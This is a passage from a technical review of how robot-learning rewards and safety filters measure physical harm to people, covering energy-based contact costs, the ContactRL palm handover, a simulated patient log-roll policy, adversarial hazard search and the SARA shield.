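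The derivation assumes that no energy turns into heat while the tissue is being compressed. Real tissue absorbs some energy then, so the peak force can differ from the value calculated from the spring model. The hand's speed after impact also depends on how much it bounces. A free hand struck at 1.4 metres per second would move off at about 1.25 metres per second if it stayed with the robot and at 2.5 if it bounced perfectly. The difference matters if the hand could then hit something behind it, such as a shelf.

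### A needle and a foam ball

Energy has some advantages over force as a measure of harm. *On Peak and Integral Criteria to Assess Physical Contact in Human-Robot-Collaboration (HRC)* (Clever, Byner and colleagues, 2022) proposes it as an alternative to the peak forces and pressures in the specification. Zanella and colleagues add that energy combines force and duration in a single number, and they cite skull tests in which the energy needed for a fracture varied less with loading speed than the peak force did. But these tests concern serious injuries, and pain doesn't rise in proportion to energy.

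To illustrate the problem, they compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle produces a pressure above 1,000 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) and sharp pain, while the ball stays below 50 N/cm² and causes dull pain or none. They don't cite an experiment for this comparison, but the mechanics support it in two ways.

The allowed energy depends partly on contact area. For a small contact, the pressure limit determines the allowed force. On the back of the hand, the limit for slow pressing is 190 N/cm², so a contact of 0.1 cm² may press with only 19 newtons. With the stiffness unchanged, that force corresponds to about 0.0024 joules, less than a fiftieth of the 0.13 joules allowed for a blunt contact. The pig-tissue limits for clamped contact, 0.05 to 0.09 joules, are also below 0.13 joules. A cost function that applied the 0.13-joule limit to every shape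 would therefore accept contacts that can cut skin.

Foam padding also takes up some of the energy. Suppose the 5 kg robot has padding a tenth as stiff as the hand and thick enough not to compress fully. At 1.4 metres per second, the peak force drops from 280 to about 84 newtons, and the hand takes up only about 9% of the energy. But $\tfrac12\mu v^2$ contains neither stiffness nor area, so it gives 0.52 joules with or without the padding. A cost based on it would not reward a policy for touching a person with a padded forearm instead of a bare metal joint.

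Dividing energy by contact area would fix part of this. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report on contact with moving machine parts, does so for impacts on the body from the shoulders down. It allows 0.18 joules per square centimetre for contacts that should stay below the pain limit, and 1.0 for contacts that may cause a slight bruise and happen to a person at most once a day. Park, Haddadin and colleagues used a much higher limit for bruising, 2.52 joules per square centimetre. The draft excludes sharp edges and assumes a contact area of at least 0.8 cm², so it doesn't cover needles either. It has not been published, and its last recorded status is a referral back to the ISO committee.

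Zanella and colleagues suggest adjusting the force limit for area, so that a contact of 2 cm² would allow twice the speed of one of 1 cm². Under the standard, this works only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. On the back of the hand, the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² reaches the force limit of 140 newtons at about 0.7 cm², and a larger area doesn't raise the allowed speed further. Their speed limits for the hand imply forces of about 200 newtons for slow contact and 400 for impacts, well above the standard's 140 and 280, possibly because they multiplied a pressure limit by 1 cm². The ratios between their speeds are unaffected, but the speeds for the hand are too high to use.

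### Power and slow pressing

Zanella and colleagues also argue that limiting energy is not enough, because a robot can stay within the limit and still release its energy suddenly. Two contacts that transfer the same energy can differ considerably in power, the rate at which the energy flows. A 5 kg robot moving at 0.23 metres per second and a 50 kg robot moving at 0.07 metres per second both transfer 0.13 joules to a clamped hand and reach a force of 140 newtons. The lighter robot takes about 13 milliseconds, with a peak power of 16 watts, while the heavier one takes 41 milliseconds and peaks at 5 watts.

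It isn't clear whether the same amount of energy hurts more when it is transferred quickly or slowly. Volunteers tolerated higher forces in brief blows than in slow pressing, which suggests that a faster rise in force isn't necessarily worse. However, the small Magdeburg pilot study found that power density predicted pain better than force or pressure across different impactors, and some head-injury research links severity to the rate of energy transfer. The argument for limiting power is stronger for control than for tissue damage, because a powerful motor can push a person suddenly even after a gentle first touch. Constrained reinforcement learning could use separate budgets for power and energy.

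When a robot presses slowly, its kinetic energy is close to zero. *Energy-aware robot control in physical human-robot interaction* (2022) explains that the force then comes from the controller, which acts like a spring stretched between the arm and its target. If a hand blocks the arm while the target keeps moving, the spring stretches further and the force grows. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau, 2026) therefore limits the sum of the kinetic energy and the energy in this virtual spring to $F_{\max}^2/2k$.

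In slow pressing, the force this limit allows depends on the stiffness of the controller's virtual spring. A spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre stores 0.13 joules when pressing with only 16 newtons. If the spring is stiffer than the hand, the force can exceed 140 newtons while the stored energy is still within the limit. For slow contact, a cost based on contact force would be more direct.

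### Energy as a training cost

A natural cost is the transferred energy divided by the limit for the body part. In the spring model, this ratio is the square of the corresponding force ratio:

$$c=\frac{\Delta K}{E_{\max}}=\frac{\mu k v^2}{F_{\max}^2}=\left(\frac{F}{F_{\max}}\right)^2 .$$

A blow at half the force limit has a cost of 0.25, one at the limit has a cost of 1, and one at twice the limit has a cost of 4. The cost is smooth and varies over the robot's whole range of working speeds, which HIC doesn't do. It also rises faster than force, so it discourages rare hard blows more than a cost proportional to force would. But it adds no information about harm beyond the force limit.

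The main advantage of transferred energy is that a computer can calculate it before contact, from the masses and the approach speed. The simulator doesn't have to resolve a collision that lasts a few milliseconds, and the policy can receive a signal while there is still time to slow down. But someone has to decide which collision to assume when calculating the cost, and a policy penalized for every possible collision may learn to avoid people altogether.

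A simulator can also identify which body part the robot hits and whether the person can recoil, information that real robots often lack. Zanella and colleagues estimate that the Panda could move more than ten times as fast if it were certain that it could only hit a less sensitive part, such as an arm, and that the person could recoil. Without that certainty, its speed is limited to about 0.10 metres per second in case it hits the face of someone who is clamped in place. In training, the simulator can apply the right limit to every contact, but the finished policy will need cameras or other sensors to distinguish these situations.

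The formula's constants are its weakest part. The specification gives one stiffness for hands and fingers together, whereas DGUV describes separate force-deformation curves for 24 places on the body. If a spot on the hand were twice as stiff as the specification assumes, a blow calculated to produce 280 newtons would produce about 400, and the cost would be half what it should be. Errors in the force limit matter even more because the formula squares that limit. For a blow to the thigh, the specification allows 440 newtons, but the Fraunhofer tests support only about 220, which would reduce the energy limit to about a quarter.

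The cost also depends on the person's movement. If someone swings a free hand at 1 metre per second into a stationary arm with an effective mass of 5 kg, about 0.27 joules go into the hand, roughly half the transient limit. The policy would be penalised for a blow it didn't start. That could teach it to yield or keep its distance, but it also adds random variation that the policy can't control. Comparing the cost with a second one, calculated for each contact as if the robot had stood still, would separate the robot's contribution from the person's.

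## Two policies trained with bodily load in the reward

Two research groups have trained policies with rewards that include a measure of what happens to a person's body, though neither used transferred energy. A University of Glasgow group used the force on a person's palm, and a University of California, San Diego group used the movement of a patient's spine and injured joints. Both gave the harm term a fixed weight instead of a separate budget, so the designers had to decide how much force or movement to accept in exchange for completing the task.

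### Taking a screw from a palm

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to pick up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand, so a policy that treated every contact as a failure would be useless here.

They trained the policy in the PyBullet simulator on a model of the UR3e, a small robot arm, with a two-finger gripper. At each step, the policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and it chooses a small movement. It doesn't receive the contact force, which is used only in the reward, so it can learn to touch the hand gently but can't react to the force during contact. An episode ends when the robot grasps the object or after 150 steps.

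The reward has four terms. The first penalises distance from the hand and pays 500 points on reaching the object. Another discourages abrupt changes between steps, and a third encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it. The remaining term depends on the contact force $F_N$ in newtons:

$$r_s=\begin{cases}0 & \text{without contact}\\ 50-F_N & \text{with contact.}\end{cases}$$

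The paper gives one expression for forces up to 50 newtons and another for higher forces, but both simplify to this line. The final version doubles the term, so a touch of 5 newtons adds 90 points to the reward, one of 50 newtons adds nothing and one of 150 newtons subtracts 200.

The penalty increases with force, but 50 newtons is a weak limit because the term only changes sign there, with the same slope on both sides. Including the bonus for reaching the object, a contact that lasts one step earns $600-2F_N$ points, so hitting the hand with less than 300 newtons still scores higher than never reaching it.

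The term also rewards gentle contact, because a light touch earns up to 100 points and no contact earns zero. This matters little when touching the hand is part of the task. If a robot were wiping a table next to someone, the same term would reward it for touching them. Even in the handover, five steps of very light contact would earn as much as reaching the object, so the design relies on the grasp ending the episode. A penalty that is zero without contact and rises with force would avoid this problem.

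Other researchers have defined the force term differently. In *GentleHumanoid* (2025), a humanoid's policy receives a fixed penalty whenever the force exceeds a safety margin by more than 10 newtons, so the penalty is the same for 11 newtons over the margin as for 200. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a reward for forces that are comfortable but firm enough for the person to feel, and a penalty for force on parts of the robot that shouldn't be touching anyone. The simulated partner is a physical body, so each contact produces a reaction force. The policy that runs on the robot learns by imitating the one trained with this reward.

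### Which terms made the contact gentle

Mulkana and colleagues trained five versions of the policy with different reward weights. With only the reaching term, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated runs. Adding the force term at a weight of 1 cut that to 13% without slowing the robot down. Doubling that weight made the motion over-cautious. The researchers kept the doubled weight and added the other two terms, which brought violations down to 0.2% and the median peak force below 10 newtons.

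The first comparison is good evidence that a force term works. The last is harder to interpret because the two added terms don't include force and mainly control how the robot moves as it nears the hand. The researchers never tested those two terms without the force term, so a policy trained that way might have been nearly as gentle as the final one.

They also compared ContactRL with two constrained learners. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each training update so that the expected cost should stay within a set limit. SAC-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty on cost to soft actor-critic, the algorithm that also trained ContactRL.

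| Method | Success | Force on hand, mean ± standard deviation | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 ± 14.7 N | 0.20% | 0.50 s |
| CPO | 33.3% | 6.1 ± 44.0 N | 2.41% | 0.35 s |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 14.8 ± 29.6 N | 0.20% | 1.08 s |

ContactRL clearly did the task best but tied with SAC-Lagrangian on violations. CPO had the lowest average force but the most violations, as one would expect if most of its contacts were light and a few were very hard.

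This is weak evidence against constrained learning in general. The paper doesn't report the cost function or the budget for either constrained learner, which both strongly affect the result. Its violation figures are also inconsistent, since the one violation it reports for ContactRL in 1,000 episodes would be a rate of 0.1%.

### A flat plate and one threshold

The simulated hand is a flat plate weighing 0.5 kg. Mulkana and colleagues argue that a simulation can closely mimic a real hand if its mass and friction are right, because contact force depends on both. But in the spring model behind the standard's limits, peak force depends on stiffness as much as on mass. Friction acts mainly along the surface and has little effect on a head-on blow. The simulator also advances in steps of a sixtieth of a second, longer than the few milliseconds in which the force on a hand peaks.

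A plate has no fingers, so the policy can't learn that a fingertip differs from the middle of the palm. It also doesn't encounter a hand resting on a table.

The 50-newton limit is the same for everyone, and its origin is doubtful. The paper cites two sources for it, but neither was designed to measure when pressure on a palm becomes uncomfortable. Bilyea, French and Abdullah (2023), in *Modeling contact forces during human-robot interactions for performing activities of daily living*, measured how hard tools press during hair brushing, face wiping and shaving. Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann (2023), in *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human-Robot Collisions*, modelled the forces when a robot pinches a body part.

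Fifty newtons is still a fairly cautious figure for blunt contact. On the Fraunhofer pain curves for the back of the hand, that force would hurt about 6% of people in slow pressing and fewer than 1% in a brief blow. However, the lowest reading in that study was below 25 newtons.

The limit isn't cautious for a screw. If the gripper pushed a screw into the palm with 50 newtons over an area of 0.1 cm², the pressure would be 500 newtons per square centimetre, more than two and a half times the standard's limit for slow pressing on the back of the hand. The reward would treat this contact as neutral.

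*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines safe force more broadly, including how quickly the force rises, its impulse (force added up over time) and separate limits for fragile regions. Mulkana and colleagues also name impulse, along with duration and contact area, as factors in comfort they have yet to assess.

### Does 0.30 joules guarantee 50 newtons?

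In simulation, random variation in the policy's actions still caused late bursts of speed. For the real robot, the researchers therefore smoothed the commands and added a safety filter that keeps the gripper's kinetic energy at or below 0.30 joules. The filter assumes a mass of 0.93 kg, which limits the gripper's speed to 0.80 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces the speed and keeps the direction.

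Mulkana and colleagues write that this guarantees a force below 50 newtons, because force depends on how quickly momentum changes. The cap limits the momentum, but how quickly the momentum changes also depends on how far the hand and gripper give way, which the filter doesn't limit.

The spring model estimates the force at the energy cap, using the standard's constants for a hand, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list as 75 newtons per millimetre and 0.6 kg.

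- For a free hand, the reduced mass is about 0.36 kg, and the peak force at 0.80 metres per second is $0.80\times\sqrt{0.36\times75{,}000}$, or roughly 130 newtons.
- For a clamped hand, all the energy goes into compression, and the peak force is $\sqrt{2\times75{,}000\times0.30}$, or roughly 210 newtons.

These are calculated values, and a softer hand or a padded gripper would lower them. But a linear spring has to compress by 12 mm to absorb 0.30 joules without exceeding 50 newtons, and a clamped hand with the standard's stiffness compresses by less than 3 mm when it absorbs that much energy. Keeping the force on such a hand below 50 newtons would require an energy limit of about 0.017 joules, one eighteenth of the limit the researchers chose.

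The mass is probably too low as well. Robotiq's *Specifications* (2019) lists the gripper alone at 925 grams, so the 0.93 kg figure appears to exclude the arm. If the arm raised the effective mass to 2.5 kg, a blow at 0.80 metres per second would produce about 150 newtons on a free hand and 350 on a clamped one.

A cap on kinetic energy also doesn't limit the force of slow pressing, because the gripper hardly moves. The filter doesn't cover the closing of the gripper's fingers either. Robotiq lists a grasp force of 20 to 235 newtons, so a fold of skin caught between the fingers could receive far more than 10 newtons while the arm stood still.

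The filter would need to distinguish a free hand from a clamped one, as the SARA shield of Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) does, or assume the worse case. ContactRL applies its filter only after training. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, limit energy and power during training as well, so their policy learns with the limits in place. However, their tasks are pushing a box and sliding a tool through a maze, and they don't derive their limits from human pain or injury.

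### Why the measured forces were low

In tests with twelve healthy volunteers, a real UR3e took five objects from their palms, three times in each of two positions, for a total of 360 trials. The force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 3 newtons in most. Typical forces were highest for the cylinder and the screw and lowest for the cube.

These results are consistent with the calculation, because the policy probably touched the hand much more slowly than the filter allows. In the spring model, 10 newtons on a free hand corresponds to a speed of about 0.06 metres per second and less than 1% of the allowed energy. The low forces are therefore better evidence of how the robot approached than of the filter's guarantee, which only a contact near the energy limit would test.

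The researchers told the volunteers to act cautiously, and some also helped complete the pickup by adjusting their hands. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, half ended more than 1 cm from the target, with an average vertical error of 4.2 cm. The researchers reported that the adjustments didn't affect the force measurements. But someone who brings their palm to a gripper that has stopped short partly controls the force, and a distracted person or a patient might not make that adjustment.

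The force sensor sat between the arm and the gripper. It couldn't register a pinch between the gripper's fingers, because those forces balance inside the gripper. In a sudden impact, it would also miss much of the force that slows the gripper, unless software corrected for this. It took 250 readings a second, so it would take only one or two during a 7-millisecond blow. These limits matter little for a slow touch, but they make the trials poor evidence about brief peaks in force.

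None of the 360 trials produced a force above 50 newtons, but even if the trials were all independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%. Every trial used the filter, so the experiment can't show how safe the learned policy would have been without it.

### Rolling an injured person

First responders turn an injured person from front to back with a log roll, moving the shoulders and hips together so that the spine doesn't twist. A roll can injure someone without any painful force on the skin, so limiting contact force wouldn't prevent the main danger.

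In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Williams, Peiros and colleagues trained a policy to perform this roll in simulation. Their patient model has 21 joints, each turning about one axis: five in each arm, four in each leg and three in the middle of the back. The patient doesn't help or resist. During training, the simulator varied the patient's height from 1.4 to 2 metres, as well as the distribution of weight.

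In the simulation, the policy picks two areas of the body and a point on each, then adjusts the force at those points, up to 300 newtons horizontally and 200 vertically. The simulation contains no robot, so it does not model how one would reach around the patient and hold on.

The central penalty covers three angles of the spine: $\theta_1$ for bending forwards or backwards, $\theta_2$ for bending sideways and $\theta_3$ for twisting. It divides each by the largest angle a healthy spine can reach, squares the results and adds them up:

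$$r_{\text{spine}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i^{\text{limit}}}\right)^2 .$$

The maximum twist is 46 degrees, so a twist of 10 degrees gives a penalty of 0.047 and one of 20 degrees gives 0.19, before weighting. Because the penalty squares the twist as a fraction of its maximum, avoiding one large twist reduces the total more than removing several small ones. Bending forwards by 10 degrees gives only 0.017, because a healthy spine can bend forwards by 77 degrees. This ranking of twisting above forward bending is based on the flexibility of healthy people and may not hold for a damaged spine.

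Other terms penalise high total force, fast rolling, lifting the patient off the ground and letting the shoulders get ahead of the hips. A roll counted as safe if the spine stayed within 10 degrees in each direction. The researchers chose that limit themselves because the medical literature doesn't define an acceptable deviation.

### Who the five subjects were

The paper's abstract states that the policies ran on "5 real human models", which were simulated bodies with proportions based on measurements of real people. Williams and colleagues did not roll any people or physical dummies. They explain that tests on people would first require formal safety guarantees, and that most existing dummies are too unlike real patients to give transferable results.

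The policy had not trained on these five bodies, so they test whether it can handle new body shapes. Each version made 100 attempts on each body.

| Version | Completed rolls | Completed safely | Twist, average and peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 85.3% | 70.2% | 3.4°, 11.7° |
| Trained on one body only | 81.3% | 63.7% | 2.3°, 9.4° |
| Random contact areas | 51.5% | 4.0% | 5.6°, 18.6° |
| Constant strong push | 79.7% | 0% | 4.4°, 27.4° |
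| Trained without the spinal penalty | 59.1% | 0% | 12.1°, 25.0° |

The constant push finished almost as many rolls as the full policy but none of them safely, so the two would score similarly on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks. Removing the spinal penalty more than tripled the average twist, which is good evidence that the penalty changed the policy's behaviour.

Even so, roughly one in six of the full policy's completed rolls broke a safety limit. The violations were small, and the worst twist was 11.7 degrees, 1.7 degrees over the limit. The simulation can't show whether a twist of that size would harm someone with an unstable spine.

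Two features of the model make its angles uncertain. The head and upper torso form a single rigid piece, so the policy can't learn to protect the neck. The paper also gives the spine's stiffness in newtons per millimetre, which measures resistance to compression or stretching in a straight line, whereas a rotating joint needs torque per degree. If the simulator used a poor conversion, the same push could twist a real spine considerably more or less than the simulated one.

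### Injured joints and the 31% reduction

The researchers then trained versions of the policy that received the injured joint as an input. An extra reward term penalises movement of that joint, and the penalty reaches its maximum at a change of 15, presumably in degrees. The injury is only a label, since the paper describes no change to how the joint behaves.

According to the abstract, this reduced the motion of the injured joint by up to 31%. That figure comes from a body missing part of its right arm, with the policy protecting the shoulder above the amputation. The other reported reductions for amputation cases were between 6% and 22%.

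The penalty hardly worked for intact limbs. Knee motion fell by 7% and elbow motion didn't change, while shoulder and hip motion rose by 4% and 3%. Williams and colleagues attribute this to loose limbs, which a policy pushing on the torso can't control. The weight may also have been too low. Under the formula and listed weight, the penalty can subtract at most 3 points over a whole roll, while success earns a bonus of 200.

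Training on amputations also helped the policy complete the task. For one left-leg amputation, the share of rolls completed rose from 19% to 97%. The paper doesn't report how many of these rolls kept the spine within the safety limits.

### Surface force and joint motion

ContactRL penalises force at the skin, while the rolling policy mainly penalises movement inside the body. Each would miss harm that the other can detect. ContactRL's force term would reward a gripper that gently bent someone's finger too far back. The rolling policy also penalises total force, but it ignores contact area and body part, so a flat hand and a hard corner would receive the same penalty if they pushed equally hard.

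A care robot needs both kinds of measure. Zanella and colleagues note that long contact, as when a robot guides someone's movement, can strain joints and muscles, and that existing standards don't address this. The joint costs therefore can't come from the force and pressure limits in those standards.

Joint motion is also only a rough proxy for joint load, because the same torque moves a stiff joint less than a loose one. A simulator can calculate both torque and angle, so a designer could penalise both.

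Neither policy uses a risk curve fitted to injury data, so neither reward can be read as a probability of harm. For the palm, a designer could start from the existing pain curves for the hand. ContactRL's reward changes linearly with force, so it treats a rise from 0 to 10 newtons as being as bad as a rise from 100 to 110. On the curve for slow pressing on the back of the hand, the first rise would hurt almost nobody, while the second would increase the share of people in pain from about 44% to 53%. For an injured spine, researchers can't collect such a curve from volunteers, and the 10-degree limit remains a cautious guess.

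## Two systems that compute the harm of a collision before it happens

ContactRL and the rolling policy base their penalties on forces and movements that have already occurred in the simulator. To slow down in time, a robot needs an estimate of the harm before it touches anyone. Two systems calculate this estimate. One is an early program that searches planned workplaces for hazards, and the other is a more recent safety filter that limits a robot's speed while it works.

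### A simulated worker who provokes collisions

Before a factory puts a robot into service, engineers must analyse its hazards, and they rely mostly on checklists and experience. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) instead placed a simulated worker in a model of the workplace and used a search algorithm to steer the worker into danger. The simulated robot followed its normal program, and its safety devices responded as they would in the factory.

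At each 0.2-second step, the worker performs one of 36 combinations of walking and upper-body movement. A sequence has eight steps, so there are about 2.8 trillion possible sequences, far too many to simulate. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries some of them and returns more often to opening moves that led to danger. Simulating arm movements as well would have multiplied the number of sequences again, so the program instead checks at each moment whether any arm posture could reach the robot around the fences.

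The search is guided by a danger score, $c_D$:

$$c_D=\begin{cases}\dfrac{F_{\text{coll}}}{F_{\max}} & \text{on contact}\\[2ex] \min\!\left(\dfrac{F_{\text{virt}}}{F_{\max}}\,e^{-d},\ 1\right) & \text{without contact, up to 1.5 m apart}\\[2ex] 0.01 & \text{farther apart, or fully separated by a barrier.}\end{cases}$$

$F_{\text{coll}}$ is the predicted collision force, $F_{\max}$ is the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the body region, and $d$ is the distance in metres. $F_{\text{virt}}$ is the force that would result if the closest parts of the robot and the worker collided.

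If a collision would hit a hand with 420 newtons and the limit is 280, contact scores 1.5. Without contact, the score is 0.91 at half a metre and 0.55 at one metre, and it drops abruptly to 0.01 beyond 1.5 metres. Near-miss scores are capped at 1 so that they never exceed the score of a contact above the limit. A sequence that ends in such a contact gets a fixed bonus, while any other sequence gets a penalty of $1/c_D$, which is 100 if the worker ends up far from the robot but only about 1.1 at half a metre.

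### Predicting force from speed

Huck and colleagues calculate the predicted force by putting the robot's speed into the specification's equations, which use the masses and stiffness of the spring model. They don't use the simulator's contact solver, the software that computes how colliding bodies push on each other. As with transferred energy, the simulator therefore needs to get only positions and speeds right, but errors in the specification's constants carry over into the score.

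The calculation ignores the direction of impact because the simple human model can't provide it reliably. A robot moving away from the worker therefore scores as high as one moving towards them. Huck and colleagues call this conservative, which is true for a hazard search, where an engineer reviews every finding. But the calculation also leaves out the worker's own speed, which is 1.6 metres per second when walking, so it predicts too little force when the worker walks into a slow robot.

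### Six flawed workplaces

People who had not worked on the method designed six workplaces, each with one deliberate safety flaw. For each workplace, the researchers ran the tree search and a random search ten times each, with up to 320 sequences per run.

| Workplace | Flaw | Average sequences needed, tree / random | Missed in 10 runs, tree / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fence | Worker can reach the robot through a feed opening | 16 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
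| Sensor mat | Worker can walk around the mat and reach behind the fence | 132 / 203 | 1 / 4 |
| Table with laser scanner | Reduced speed is safe for arms and torso but not for the head | 83 / 116 | 0 / 1 |
| Light curtain | Robot stops too late at one point on its path | 15 / 29 | 0 / 0 |
| Two robots, two scanners | Worker in one zone can reach the other robot | 69 / 174 | 0 / 2 |
| Heavy workpiece | Speed limit ignores the weight of the load | 25 / 71 | 0 / 0 |

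Overall, the tree search missed the hazard once in 60 runs and the random search missed it seven times. If the two were equally reliable, a difference this large would arise about 6% of the time, so the misses alone are fairly weak evidence that the tree search is better. The tree search was also faster on average in all six workplaces, which strengthens the case for it.

The laser-scanner table and the heavy workpiece are the best arguments for a score based on force. In both cases, the robot had already slowed down, and the danger came from the body part it could hit or the mass it was carrying. A score based only on distance and speed would not have included either factor.

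The grading caused the tree search's one miss, at the sensor mat. The search found a collision that scored fairly high but stayed below the force limit, and kept returning to it instead of looking for a worse one.

A similar problem appeared when Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a simulated pedestrian to expose flaws in a mobile robot. Collisions earned 100 to 200 points and near misses up to 1 point per step. When the rewards added up over time, the pedestrian often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, step back so that it restarted, and repeat. The researchers then rewarded only the highest risk in each episode and no longer saw this behaviour.

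A robot policy would be trained to lower such a score, but summing the score over steps would still cause a problem. With the 2021 formula, two steps at half a metre from the hand in the example would add 1.8 to the total, more than the 1.5 added by the collision itself. A policy trained on the sum could get a lower total by hitting the hand once and leaving than by working carefully beside it.

### The SARA shield

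The SARA shield is a safety filter that checks a robot's movements just before they happen. Its developers, at the Technical University of Munich, first posted *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* in December 2024. The shield builds on an earlier one from *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), which stopped the robot before any collision could occur. The newer shield allows contact if the robot's energy is low enough.

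In every control cycle, the shield

1. takes the next small step of the planned movement and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, ending in a full stop;
2. calculates all the space that each robot link and each body part could occupy during that time;
3. looks for overlaps, which mean that contact is possible, and classifies each possible contact as clamped or free;
4. compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact;
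5. lets the robot take the step if every possible contact passes, and otherwise carries out the last braking manoeuvre that did pass.

The shield's safety guarantee relies on the robot starting at rest and taking a step only if it already has a verified way to stop.

The shield uses reachability analysis to calculate where a person's body parts could be, assuming that each can move at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction. After a tenth of a second, a hand could be up to 16 cm from where it was. The shield adds a margin for errors and delays in tracking the person.

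A contact counts as free only if the shield can rule out clamping. It can do so if the body part can't reach a table, a wall or a second robot link in that time, if the gap between the robot and that surface is wider than the body part, or if the whole robot link is moving away from the surface. If two hands could be lying on top of each other, the shield adds their widths together.

The developers base the energy limits for blunt parts on the pain-based limits in the ISO standard, and those for sharp parts on the tests on pig tissue. As a result, a wedge may strike a free hand with 2 joules, while a blunt surface may strike it with only 0.49. The wedge's limit is higher because it is meant to prevent cuts, while the blunt limit is meant to prevent pain. A designer who divided energy by these limits to get a training cost would teach the policy to prefer the wedge, even though it isn't gentler.

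The guarantee also requires the person's position, which took a motion-capture system to obtain in the experiments, and a model of every surface that could trap someone. It assumes that people don't move into a harmful contact themselves. Under the spring model, a free hand swung at 1.6 metres per second into a stationary arm with an effective mass of 5 kg would transfer about 0.69 joules. That is more than the blunt limit, but the shield would calculate the robot's energy as zero.

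### How much faster the robot can work

The developers included the shield in the tabletop simulation that compared the safe motion unit with a fixed speed cap. They had recorded the people's movements while the robot stood still. The table shows how much of its path the robot completed with a sharp tool, relative to a robot with no safety method.

| Safety method | Path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
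| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Adapted safe motion unit | 80.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.5% |

On a real robot working beside a person, the shield reached 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the method that stops just before contact.

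Distinguishing free from clamped contact accounts for about 10 percentage points of the gain. The developers report the same gain for blunt tools, which is puzzling because their limits for these tools are identical for both types of contact, so the distinction should have made no difference.

### What the collision tests measured

For clamped contact, the developers drove the robot into a certified force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested four tool shapes on five simulated body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand so that the shield would classify the contact as clamping, so the test didn't check whether the shield can detect clamping itself. For sharp tools, they calculated the force limits from the energy limits, so the test can't show whether skin would be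 cut.

To test free contact, the developers had the robot strike a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg and calculated the pendulum's energy from how high it swung. The energy never exceeded the limit, which they set between 0.1 and 0.7 joules.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Conservation of energy implies that the pendulum can't receive more energy than the robot had, which is the reverse of the developers' argument that the robot's energy can't have been higher than the pendulum's. If a robot and a pendulum of equal effective mass stayed together after impact, the pendulum would receive only a quarter of the robot's energy. At higher speeds the measured energy was well below the limit, and the developers suspect that the contact was not fully elastic.

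### Rare violations and average costs

The shield's energy limits could go into a training cost instead. The main argument for keeping them in a filter is that a budget on average cost permits rare but severe violations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, and *SteinGate* (2026) both warn that such a budget doesn't make every run safe.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also failed the ordinary constraint, which only requires the average cost over all episodes to stay within the budget. Constrained policy optimization, which they tested on one task, met that constraint with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

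Stricter constraints didn't solve this in navigation. When the researchers constrained the worst episodes specifically, the robots largely stopped doing the task before those episodes came within budget. But in simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget and still performed well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that rare violations can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

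These tasks involved no people, and the cost counted violations without grading their severity. The results are a good reason not to rely on an average budget to prevent injuries, but they don't show how a cost that rises steeply with contact energy would perform.

### Filtering a policy that never learned the limits

The best evidence for a filter comes from policies trained without one. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) put a filter based on the SARA shield around two kinds of policy trained only on demonstrations: a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model.

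A real robot arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into a mouth, usually on a printed face. The energy limits were strict. The fork's limit of 0.001 joules allows an effective mass of 3 kg to move at no more than 2.6 cm per second.

Without the filter, the policies completed 79% of their attempts but violated the safety conditions 56% of the time. A violation meant that the robot could have touched the person with too much energy, whether or not it did. In the sorting task, any possible contact was a violation. With the filter, the policies completed 80% of their attempts with no recorded violations.

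This filter only slows the robot along its intended path. When Römer and colleagues instead used a control barrier function, which steers the robot away from the person, success at sorting fell from 80% to 43%. The robot often ended up in positions that were missing from the demonstrations, and the policy couldn't continue from there. The researchers had also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that braking wouldn't produce inputs unlike those in the demonstrations. A policy that takes the robot's speed as an input might perform worse with the filter.

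Success rates also don't measure lost time. Sorting took about 33 seconds with a person present and 22 without, though the second test also used fixed starting positions for the blocks.

### Interruptions and what training can do about them

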